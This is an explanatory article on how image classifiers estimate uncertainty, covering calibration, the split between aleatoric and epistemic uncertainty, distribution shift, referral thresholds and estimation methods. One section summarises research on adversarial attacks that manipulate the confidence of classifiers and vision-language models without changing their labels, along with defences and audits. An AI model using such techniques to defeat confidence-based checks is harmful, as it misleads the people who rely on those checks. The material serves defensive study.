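# Uncertainty estimates in deployed image classifiers and harm to users

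## What does it mean for an image classifier to be uncertain?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Hospitals use classifiers to read scans, pharmacies to check pills, walkers to name plants and mushrooms, and security firms to look for weapons in camera footage. People also ask chatbots to identify things in pictures, and chatbots answer in sentences. Most classifiers also produce a number that should track how likely the label is to be right. Researchers call this number an uncertainty estimate, or a confidence when a high value means little doubt. Its practical use is to flag wrong labels before someone relies on them, for example by swallowing a pill or eating a mushroom.

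### From photograph to label

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks. The early layers turn a picture's pixels into features, a list of numbers that summarises shapes, textures and colours. One common network produces 768 features per picture. For each label, the last layer takes a weighted sum of the features and adds a constant. The result is a score called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) writes this as z = Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the list of features for a picture x, z is the list of logits, and W and b hold the weights and constants that the network learned in training.

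The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. For a list of n labels, the probability of label j is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. The classifier returns the label with the largest probability, and that probability is the softmax confidence, which many papers call the "maximum softmax probability", or MSP. It requires no extra computation, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as the baseline that other signals should outperform.

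The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* works through a toy classifier with three labels. A picture gets scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier therefore labels the picture "chicken", with a softmax confidence of 0.69.

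The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so subtracting 10 from all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. A network could therefore give very low scores to cat, chicken and dog, as one might hope it would for a photograph of a sofa, and softmax would still return "chicken" at 0.69. The probabilities have to add up to 1 over the listed labels, which don't include "none of these" unless somebody adds it.

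Chatbots run softmax too, but over the possible next pieces of text. Their probabilities concern words, and only indirectly mushrooms.

### What a reading of 0.98 means

A softmax output has the form of a probability. Whether it behaves like one is a separate matter, and the name for that property is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

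P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

If a classifier gives 100 labels with a confidence of 0.8, we should expect 80 to be right. *Beyond ECE* (2026) states the same condition for a finite set of pictures: of all the predictions with confidence c, the fraction that are right should be c. A confidence of 0.98 is therefore a claim about frequency, and the only way to check it is to gather many predictions with that confidence on pictures whose true labels are known.

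Nothing in softmax forces the claim to hold, and the usual way of training networks gives it a reason to fail. Training adjusts the weights to shrink a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For each training picture, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true label. If the toy picture really shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. The label is already right, but the loss can still fall. One way is to multiply every score by the same number, say 3.3:

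| Label | Score | Probability | Score × 3.3 | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 1.0 | 0.21 | 3.30 | 0.02 |
| Chicken | 2.2 | 0.69 | 7.26 | 0.98 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.99 | under 0.01 |

The loss drops to 0.02, but the classifier is no better at telling chickens from dogs, because the scaling doesn't change the order of the scores for any picture and so doesn't change any label. According to Dive into Deep Learning, the loss can keep falling this way without limit once a model labels all its training pictures correctly. Guo and colleagues offer much the same explanation for overconfidence in large networks, which have enough capacity to fit their training pictures almost perfectly. If a new picture gets the same scores but is actually a dog, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 0.69 before the scaling and 0.98 after it.

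A well-calibrated confidence score describes accuracy across a group of pictures, but doesn't identify which ones are misclassified. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with a constant score. Applied to images, the example is a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures and assigns 0.90 to every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help find the other 10%. Finding them, a task known as error detection, requires a score that ranks wrong labels below right ones, which calibration does not guarantee. This matters to the person receiving a result because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) observe in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a patient cares much more about the reliability of her own test result than about the test's average reliability.

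### A hidden feature and a missing animal

Researchers classify the uncertainty in a prediction by its source. The two usual terms are aleatoric, which *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains as "relating to chance", and epistemic, "relating to knowledge".

Aleatoric uncertainty is doubt that comes from the image itself, which more training data would not remove. For example, if an edible and a poisonous mushroom species have the same brown cap and differ only in the gills underneath, a photo taken from directly above doesn't show which species it is. A classifier trained on ten million such photos could still do no better than the odds of finding each species where the photo was taken. Softmax can express this uncertainty. Dive into Deep Learning describes a blurry photo that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt, and the expected loss is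 lowest if the model outputs 0.6 and 0.4. In this case, at least, training pushes the model's confidence in the right direction.

Uncertainty can also arise when a classifier trained only on foxes, badgers and dogs is given a sharp, well-lit photograph of a raccoon dog. A zoologist would identify the animal at once. The classifier's uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from what the model has not learned and that more or better data could remove it. Training never penalised the model for a confident answer about a raccoon dog, so its softmax confidence may be low or high.

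*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the common definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that shrinks with more training data, conflicts with the field's standard measure of it. In Young's construction, all the training data come from one region and carry no information about the labels in a second region. More samples from the first region never help, but a single sample from the second can settle what its labels are. The raccoon dog looks like a similar case. Another million photographs of foxes and badgers would not help the classifier identify it, but a modest set of raccoon dog photographs and a new label probably would.

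The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the model has only one measurement but separate when a second is added. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise names extra measurements as a practical way to cut aleatoric uncertainty. If a mushroom app can ask for a second photograph, taken from below, it can remove uncertainty that no amount of training could. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues the same about chatbots, which can ask the user a follow-up question. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also note that adding measurements raises epistemic uncertainty. The mushroom model now has to learn gills as well as caps, and its epistemic uncertainty is higher until it has seen enough gills.

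The two words are best read as a rough guide to remedies. A better look at the object can help with one kind of doubt, while the other needs better training data or a person who already knows the animal. Measuring each kind is harder, partly because researchers use each word for several different formulas.

### When the pictures change

The raccoon dog is an example of distribution shift, a common problem in which the images a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test datasets for studying this problem, describes medical models trained on patients from a few hospitals and used in others, and wildlife models used with new camera traps. It also includes changes in the proportions of different groups of people, because a model may do much worse on a group that is rare in the training data than its average performance suggests. *Out-of-Distribution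 Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) separates two forms of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the pictures change between training and use, but the correct label for any given picture does not (P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same, where X is the picture and Y the label). Its example is a dog that sits on grass in the training photographs and later appears in a raincoat against a dark background. In semantic shift, the relation between picture and label changes, as when the object belongs to no class in the training set. Either shift can produce an out-of-distribution image, which is one unlike the training data because the object is unknown or the picture is unusual.

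Shift also undermines calibration, which is defined by how often predictions are correct over a particular population of images. A new hospital brings a new population. Predictions shown with 0.98 confidence might be correct 98 times in 100 at the old hospital but 85 times in 100 at the new one, with no change in the display. Doctors tend to become cautious in unfamiliar situations, but according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, machine-learning systems can be poor at recognising that the context has changed, and so they keep making wrong predictions with confidence.

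### Thresholds and referral

A threshold turns a confidence into a decision. In the scheme that Shin and Kim describe, the system returns its label if the confidence is at or above the threshold and abstains otherwise. The answer rate is the share of images that the model labels. Referral means withholding the label on a doubtful image and passing the image to a person. If 800 of 1,000 photographs reach a threshold of 0.9, the answer rate is 80% and a person has to review the other 200. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and gives that person more images to review.

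*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea of withholding uncertain labels to C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's rule withholds the label when the largest class probability falls below 1 − λ, where λ is the loss from a referral divided by the loss from an error. If a wrong label is fifty times as bad as a referral to an expert, λ is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.98.

Chow's rule requires true probabilities. If a classifier is overconfident, so that labels it scores at 0.98 are right only 90 times in 100, the rule accepts some labels that it should reject. In this simple form, the rule also treats all errors as equally bad, which makes it a poor fit for identifying mushrooms. Calling an edible species poisonous wastes food, but calling a poisonous species edible can kill someone. Even when a score of 0.98 for "edible" is accurate, a person about to eat the mushroom still faces a 2 in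 100 chance that the label is wrong.

Referral can also be based on something other than softmax confidence. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to withhold a label. Ambiguity rejection covers cases where the model cannot recover the right relation between picture and label, for instance because a deciding feature is missing, like the gills. Novelty rejection covers pictures too unlike the training data, like the raccoon dog. A separate filter can detect novelty before the classifier runs by comparing each picture with the training set. Detecting ambiguity usually relies on the classifier's own output, so the result depends heavily on the quality of that confidence signal.

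A confident error is a wrong label whose confidence is high enough for the system or user to accept it. Referring only low-confidence cases to a human cannot catch these errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe classifiers as failing silently in such cases, and give the example of a diagnosis model that classifies difficult cases with high confidence when it should flag them for a human.

### From a wrong label to an injury

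Catching the error inside the software is only part of the job. Suppose an app labels a poisonous mushroom edible. For an uncertainty estimate to prevent the poisoning, the following has to happen:

1. The classifier gives the wrong label.
2. The uncertainty signal rises on that picture.
3. The app displays the signal.
4. The person notices it and understands it as a reason for doubt.
5. The person changes what they were going to do.
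6. The changed action avoids the injury.

An uncertainty estimate fails to protect the user if any step between the classifier and the user's decision fails. The classifier may report low uncertainty when it is wrong. The app may show the species name in large type and leave out the confidence score. The user may mistake "71%" for a good mark, or accept the label despite the doubt. Accepting a system's answer when it is wrong is called over-reliance. A user who hesitates may ask a friend who makes the same mistake, or may have already eaten the specimen.

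If each of the five links after the wrong label holds 80% of the time when the one before it holds, the whole chain holds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A better signal raises only one of those five probabilities.

With referral, the system withholds the label, so the user no longer has to notice a number and interpret it. The outcome then depends on a second person, who needs the time and knowledge to classify the image correctly. Some systems act on uncertainty without involving a person. Guo and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its camera network cannot confidently predict whether something is in the road.

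An image classifier can harm people who never asked it for a label, such as a pedestrian in front of a car with automatic braking, dinner guests served mushrooms that a cook identified with a classifier, or a man whose umbrella a security camera labels as a rifle. The harm need not be a bodily injury. It can also be a search at gunpoint, or a treatment that comes too late because a classifier labeled a scan "normal". These people usually don't see the classifier's output, so they have no chance to doubt it. Their safety depends on whether a cook, a guard, a doctor or a braking system acts on the uncertainty for them.

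## Which images get a wrong label with high confidence?

A classifier gives an image a wrong label with high confidence when the image's features produce a much higher score for that label than for any other, because softmax turns large gaps between scores into high confidence. In some of these images the deciding feature is hidden, others show something the network never learned, and a few have been altered to cause the error.

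### Look-alikes

Many labels come in groups that differ only in details. *Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026), a study of aircraft in overhead images, notes that differences between classes are small, while differences within a class are large because one label can cover several variants with different shapes. The deciding detail may also be missing from the picture. *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018* (2025), which compares plant-identification software with human experts, gives examples: a plant may have no flower or fruit when photographed, and photographs seldom show latex or roots. Even the best experts confuse such plants or disagree about them.

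This uncertainty is aleatoric, but the classifier's confidence can still be high. Suppose 95 of every 100 training mushrooms with a certain brown cap were edible and the other five were a poisonous lookalike. They all look the same from above, so the best possible output, which is also perfectly calibrated, is 0.95 for "edible". The five poisonous ones then get the wrong label with 0.95 confidence, and a threshold of 0.9 accepts them.

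In *WeedNet* (2025), a weed classifier's accuracy fell to 60.6% on look-alike species. The paper recommends collecting photographs that show the distinguishing features rather than just more photographs. This is the right remedy if the errors occur because those features are missing from the photographs.

Confidence does not fall reliably near the border between two classes. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, mapped photographs of skin lesions by the features that a classifier computed to label them benign or malignant. Some photographs came from a hospital that supplied no training data. Most of the confident errors were at the border, where confidence should have been low. Some malignant lesions from the new hospital resembled benign ones because they were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the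 training data.

### Objects missing from the list

A mushroom app may have been trained on an edible species but not on its poisonous lookalike. Its uncertainty about a photo of the lookalike is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing training data. Softmax cannot express this uncertainty directly, because it must divide 100% of the probability among the labels used in training.

Take the classifier from the previous section that knows only foxes, badgers and dogs, and show it a raccoon dog. Suppose the logits are 9 for fox, 4 for badger and 3 for dog:

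| Label | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox | 9 | 8,103.1 | 99.1% |
| Badger | 4 | 54.6 | 0.7% |
| Dog | 3 | 20.1 | 0.2% |

The 99.1% means that "fox" scored far higher than "badger" and "dog", not that the animal looks much like a fox. An image of a real fox with logits of 20, 15 and 14 would also get 99.1%, because the percentage depends only on the gaps between logits.

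Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Many image networks use a rule called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

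Now take a picture x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions, and each is convex, the picture eventually enters a last region and never leaves it. From then on the logit for label k is

zₖ = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are that region's weights and constant for the label. As α grows, the gap between the top label and any other grows in proportion, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. If we ignore the constants, doubling α turns logits of 9, 4 and 3 into 18, 8 and 6, and 99.1% becomes 99.995%. The proof needs only a mild condition, that no two labels have identical weights in a region, and it then holds for almost every starting picture.

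Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common way to correct overconfidence, only makes the effect appear farther from the training examples. Changing the architecture can remove it. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from the training examples. These networks give every label nearly the same probability when an input is far from all of those examples.

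The paper notes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because a pixel cannot be brighter than white. It therefore also reports experiments. The researchers scaled up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) was 99.9% confident, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. The network remained more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the results. On photographs of house numbers, which fit none of its ten labels, its average confidence should have been close to 10%, but it was 80%, compared with 95% on ordinary test pictures.

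In practice, feature overlap may matter more than extrapolation. Pearce and colleagues argued this in 2021, according to *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), a paper on classifying text. On this account, the network gives a known and an unknown object nearly the same features, so the last layer cannot separate them.

Hein and colleagues reported a result that fits that explanation. They trained a network to give uniform probabilities on noise, including noise altered to produce high confidence. Its average confidence on house numbers dropped from 0.80 to 0.26, but stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose everyday objects and animals are much closer to the training pictures. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which concerns plant disease, likewise describes unknowns that resemble the known classes as much harder to detect, and adds that standard tests contain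 too few of them. These unknowns matter most to people gathering food, who rarely photograph things unrelated to the known classes.

*PolypSAM-Open* (Hasan, Shahriar and colleagues, 2026), a colonoscopy study, found that a model trained on polyps rated surgical instruments as slightly more familiar than polyps. The model is not a classifier but a segmentation model, which outlines a polyp in the picture instead of choosing a label for the whole. The study compared 120 pictures of polyps with 590 pictures of surgical instruments, none of which had appeared in training. It measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen instrument gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen polyp, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The standard fine-tuned model scored 0.43.

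In a redesigned version of the model, softmax confidence scored 0.51, because instruments have crisp edges that the model outlines with high confidence. A different score, based on each picture's distance from the typical polyp in feature space, reached 0.95. The researchers gave the model a box around each instrument to simulate a mistake by an earlier detection step. The experiment therefore measures what happens after such a mistake, not how often one occurs during a colonoscopy.

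### Blur, frost and poor light

Blur can destroy the detail that distinguishes two labels, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. If a person can still recognise a car through frost but the network can't because it was trained on clear pictures, the uncertainty is epistemic. In both cases, confidence should fall as fast as accuracy.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six networks on ImageNet, a standard image collection with a thousand everyday labels. They damaged the images in 19 ways, including fog, frost, motion blur and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. In the three older designs, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and their overconfidence became extreme.

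The three newer designs started out underconfident, meaning their labels were right more often than their confidence suggested. Their confidence fell too slowly as the damage increased, which partly cancelled this underconfidence, so two of them ended up well calibrated or slightly overconfident. The third, ConvNeXt, stayed underconfident even on the most damaged pictures. The older and newer networks also differed on a new set of ordinary photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points in the older networks and shrank by 2.2 to 3.7 points in the newer ones.

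The newer networks' good calibration on ImageNet did not carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four network designs, two old and two new, on about 10,000 pictures of skin lesions and then tested them on damaged pictures. In all four, calibration got worse as accuracy fell. The researchers conclude that the newer networks were well calibrated on ImageNet because they had been trained on vast numbers of similar pictures, not because of their design. A skin app built on a modern network may therefore behave like one built on an old network.

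Poor lighting can also add misleading features to an image. In an example from Bungert and colleagues, brightening a photograph of a malignant lesion made the skin look lighter and smoother, as it does around benign lesions, and the classifier's mistake went undetected. A warning based only on missing detail would not flag such a picture, because it looks clear.

### Known objects in unusual views and styles

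Three test collections show familiar objects in unfamiliar ways. ObjectNet shows household objects from odd angles and in unexpected rooms. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions instead of photographs. ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs, selected because ResNet-50, a common older network, got them wrong. Networks mislabel such pictures partly because they have learned cues that usually accompany an object, like a kitchen around a kettle, and these cues are missing or suggest a different object. A person can usually name the object, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

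On ImageNet-A, Hekler and colleagues again found that calibration declined sharply in the older networks but hardly changed in the newer ones. The comparison is unfair to ResNet-50, one of the older networks, because the pictures were chosen for its failures on them, so almost any confidence it reports is too high. The pictures were not chosen for the failures of the other two older designs, but their calibration declined as well.

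Pretraining on broad collections of pictures seems to improve calibration. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on changes that occur in real use, such as new scanners, new camera locations and different styles of picture. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks trained on very broad data) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging several networks helped further. This improvement is relative, so it is compatible with the poor results on damaged skin images.

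Models that connect pictures with language still make confident errors on unusual pictures. *OODBench* (2026) reports that CLIP and BLIP2, two models that can judge whether a category name fits a picture, confidently rejected categories that did fit. It also tested ten leading vision-language models, the kind chatbots use to answer questions about photographs. All ten did significantly worse on the hardest unfamiliar street scenes than on ordinary ones.

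### Wrong and contested labels

If annotators all mislabel a certain kind of spot in the same way, the network minimizes its training loss by predicting that wrong label with high confidence. There is no reason to expect any uncertainty estimate computed from that network to rise for these spots, because the training data are plentiful and the labels agree. If annotators instead disagree at random, the disagreement shows up as aleatoric uncertainty, as it did with the blurry shirt.

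Contested labels are common in medicine. For one of their tasks, Bungert and colleagues used lung nodules that four raters had each scored for malignancy from 1 to 5. They counted a nodule as malignant if its average score exceeded 2. Two nodules with averages of 1.75 and 2.25 get opposite labels, although the raters scored them similarly. A classifier trained on those labels without the individual scores gets no information about the raters' uncertainty.

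Bad labels also inflate counts of confident errors, because some of the errors are the annotators' and not the classifier's. When Bungert and colleagues examined the most confident mistakes on skin lesions, they found one image labeled "malignant" deep inside the cluster of benign images. They suggested that this type of lesion was too rare in the training data or that the label was wrong. If the label was wrong, the classifier's prediction was correct. Such cases will tend to be at the top of the list when researchers rank mistakes by confidence, so an expert should check the labels there before researchers attribute the errors to the classifier.

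### Rare classes and under-represented groups

Training minimises the average loss, and a class that makes up one picture in a thousand contributes very little to it. The network may therefore fit that class poorly and tend to give its pictures more common labels. This uncertainty is epistemic, because more pictures of the rare class would reduce it.

Bungert and colleagues tested an extreme case by leaving two subtypes of skin lesion, one benign and one malignant, out of the training data. Every picture still had a correct label, either "benign" or "malignant". The researchers ranked the predictions by softmax confidence, removed the least confident ones step by step, and averaged the error rate over all the steps. The average was 0.5% on subtypes seen in training and 49% on the missing ones, about what random guessing between two labels would give. Removing the least confident predictions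 hardly helped, so wrong predictions mostly did not have lower confidence than correct ones.

Patient groups are usually under-represented in the training data rather than completely absent, and an overall calibration test can then miss the problem. Suppose that predictions at 0.98 confidence are right 98% of the time for 99% of patients, and 60% of the time for the remaining 1%. Overall, these predictions are right 97.6% of the time, which looks like good calibration.

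Warnings based on past mistakes can also miss rarely observed species. iNaturalist, a website where volunteers identify wildlife, lists species that people often confuse with the one on the page. *CrypticBio* (2025) explains that this list depends on recorded misidentifications and may not appear at all for rarely observed species. A user who sees no list might conclude that the species has no look-alikes.

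### Deliberately altered images

An attacker can alter an image too slightly for a person to notice and still change the network's output. The best-known attacks change the label. The altered image differs from anything in training, so epistemic uncertainty should rise, and sometimes it does. In *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025), common attacks on a classifier of facial attributes sharply raised an uncertainty estimate that compares repeated runs of the network with random parts switched off. But in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), three strong attacks lowered both the accuracy and the uncertainty of CLIP on most of 16 datasets, so a defender can't rely on high uncertainty to detect an attack.

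Other attacks target the uncertainty estimate. They can raise confidence in a wrong label so that the error passes the threshold, or lower confidence in a correct label so that the system abstains. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) calls these over-confidence and under-confidence attacks. Enough under-confidence attacks could overwhelm the people who review referred pictures. They may also be easier to carry out, since *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found that raising a very small network's uncertainty was easier than lowering it. But lowering uncertainty is also feasible. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) shows that altered pictures of unknown objects pushed confidence above 90%, even in a group of networks trained to resist attacks.

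In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) moved correctly labelled pictures towards the border between classes and wrongly labelled ones away from it, without changing any label. In their illustration, a network was more confident after the attack when it labelled a pair of binoculars a tank than when it labelled a real tank correctly. Under the strongest attack they tried, about 20% of one network's most confident predictions were wrong. Accuracy did not change, so someone monitoring only accuracy would not notice the attack. The attack also worked without access to the network's internals, although the attacker had to know which labels were right.

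Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, altered pictures shown to four vision-language models while keeping every answer identical to the last character. Before the attack, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in roughly three of four comparisons. An attacker who knew which answers were right could reduce this to less than one in ten for the typical confidence signal. An attacker who didn't know, and used the model's own confidence to guess, still reduced it to less than one in two for the two signals tested this way. In one setting, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74% to 18%.

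These attackers had full access to fairly small open models, which is more access than most people have to a commercial chatbot. A separate model that checked the answers resisted the attacks only when the attackers had no access to it, so keeping the checker private offers some protection, though it is fragile. How much these attacks matter depends on who would gain from an error. A person who wants to get a weapon past a security camera has an obvious motive to cause one, while nobody is likely to tamper with a walker's photograph of a mushroom.

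The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the network on altered pictures with their correct labels. It protects the label better than the confidence. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared several versions and found that better accuracy under attack did not reliably bring a better ranking of errors. To keep the error rate to 5%, three strong defences could label only 18% to 26% of attacked pictures. Their own method also trains the network to keep its strength of evidence steady when a picture changes. It improved both accuracy and the ranking, but they tested it only on small pictures, and mainly against attacks aimed at the label. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) addresses the opposite problem by training on pictures altered to lower confidence in a right label.

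None of these defences helps if the model's owner is the one manipulating its confidence. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Confidential Guardian* that an owner can train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group while still labelling its members correctly. Their motivating example is a lender who sends unwanted applicants into a tedious review instead of openly refusing them. In an experiment with a classifier that estimates age from faces, they lowered confidence for white men only. Accuracy stayed at 57%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 6.7 to 17.3 percentage points.

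That gap is evidence against the owner. Rabanser and colleagues designed an audit that measures calibration on a set of test pictures and proves cryptographically that the owner ran the real model, without revealing the model to the auditor. The audit works only if the test pictures include enough of the targeted group, and even then poor calibration may have an innocent cause. It is also slow for image models. At the researchers' estimate of 333 seconds per face, checking 1,000 faces would take almost four days.

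## How are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty computed, and can they be told apart?

A single softmax output mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If a network gives a mushroom in a picture a 0.5 probability of being edible, that could mean that half of all mushrooms with this cap are edible (aleatoric), or that the network has learned little about mushrooms like this one (epistemic). Most methods for separating the two compare several outputs for the same picture. If several networks all give 0.5, the uncertainty probably comes from the picture. If their probabilities differ widely, the training data did not determine the answer.

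### Five networks, or one network run many times

The most direct method is a deep ensemble. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend training five copies of a network on the same pictures. Each copy starts from different random weights and receives the pictures in a different order, so the copies end up with different weights. To classify a new picture, the system runs every copy and averages their probabilities. Five copies need about five times the training, storage and computation of one.

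The researchers also tried giving each copy its own random sample of the training pictures, which contained only about 63% of the distinct pictures, and performance got worse. But when every copy trains on the same pictures, differences between the copies reflect only the randomness of training, and not the chance that decided which pictures were in the training set, according to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025). Five networks trained on pictures from one forest may therefore agree on a label even if pictures from another forest would have led to a different one.

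Monte Carlo dropout produces different outputs from a single network. Many networks are trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on, ran each input through the network many times with different units missing, and averaged the results. This works with any existing network trained with dropout. A system can also display the separate results, as one pharmacy system did.

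The repeated runs require extra computation. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of methods for two-label problems, used 200 runs per input and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. Doing the runs in parallel saves time but not computation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an estimate of what a model has not learned should depend on its training data. Engineers often choose the share of missing units without consulting the data, and that share affects how much the outputs vary.

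### Signals from a single run

Other methods need only one run of the model per picture. Some of them measure how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures, as did the score that separated surgical instruments from polyps in Hasan and colleagues' study.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, describe a simple version. After training, they run all the training pictures through the network once and collect the features. For each label they compute the average feature list and the covariance, which describes how the features vary together. These define a bell-shaped cloud for each label. The density at a new picture's features is

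q(z) = q(z | label 1) q(label 1) + … + q(z | label n) q(label n)

where z is the list of features and q(label) is the label's share of the training pictures. Low density means that the picture is unlike the training data, so the method treats it as high epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the ordinary softmax output, and the method trusts that output only where the density is high.

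This fails if the network gives an unknown object the same features as a known one, which is called feature collapse. To preserve differences between pictures, Mukhoti and colleagues limit how far each layer can stretch distances and add connections that carry a layer's input past it. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, their method gave a house number higher uncertainty than a familiar picture in 97.9% of comparisons, against 97.2% for disagreement among the five networks of an ensemble. The method did much worse on ImageNet-O, a hard collection of objects outside ImageNet's thousand labels. It scored 59% with a ResNet-50 network, while disagreement among three networks scored 55% and guessing would score 50%.

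Evidential networks replace softmax with an output that can express a lack of support for every label. In the version by Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, the network gives each label k an amount of evidence eₖ, which is zero or more. With K labels,

S = (e₁ + 1) + … + (e_K + 1)

probability of label k = (eₖ + 1) / S

uncertainty u = K / S

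Suppose there are ten labels and the network outputs 40 units of evidence for one and none for the rest. Then S is 50, the top probability is 0.82 and the uncertainty u is 0.2. With no evidence, S is 10, every label gets a probability of 0.1 and u is 1. When the researchers gradually rotated a handwritten 1, a softmax network labelled it 2 and then 5, with high probability. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

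The "evidence" is an output that the network learns by minimising a special loss, not a count of similar training pictures. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the resulting epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite training data, although by definition it should. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that such measures are relative, not absolute. A value of 0.2, for example, may help rank pictures but has no fixed meaning.

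| Method | Networks to train | Runs per picture | Other costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 1 | 1 | None |
| Deep ensemble | Usually 5 | 5 | Storage for every network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | About 10 to 200 | Training must include dropout |
| Feature density | 1 | 1 | One more run over the training pictures, and an average and covariance for each label |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | A different output layer and loss |

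### Splitting the total

Once a system has several outputs for a picture, it can split their uncertainty into two parts. The usual split relies on entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities spreads over the labels:

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability. With two labels it peaks at ln 2, or about 0.69, when each has half. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard formulas before criticising them:

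- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the members' own entropies.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part. Its technical name is mutual information, and it measures how much the members disagree.

Three cases with two networks and two labels, "edible" and "poisonous", show how the split works:

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
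| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The first two rows have identical averages, so someone who sees only the averaged probabilities can't tell whether both networks are uncertain about a picture or the two disagree.

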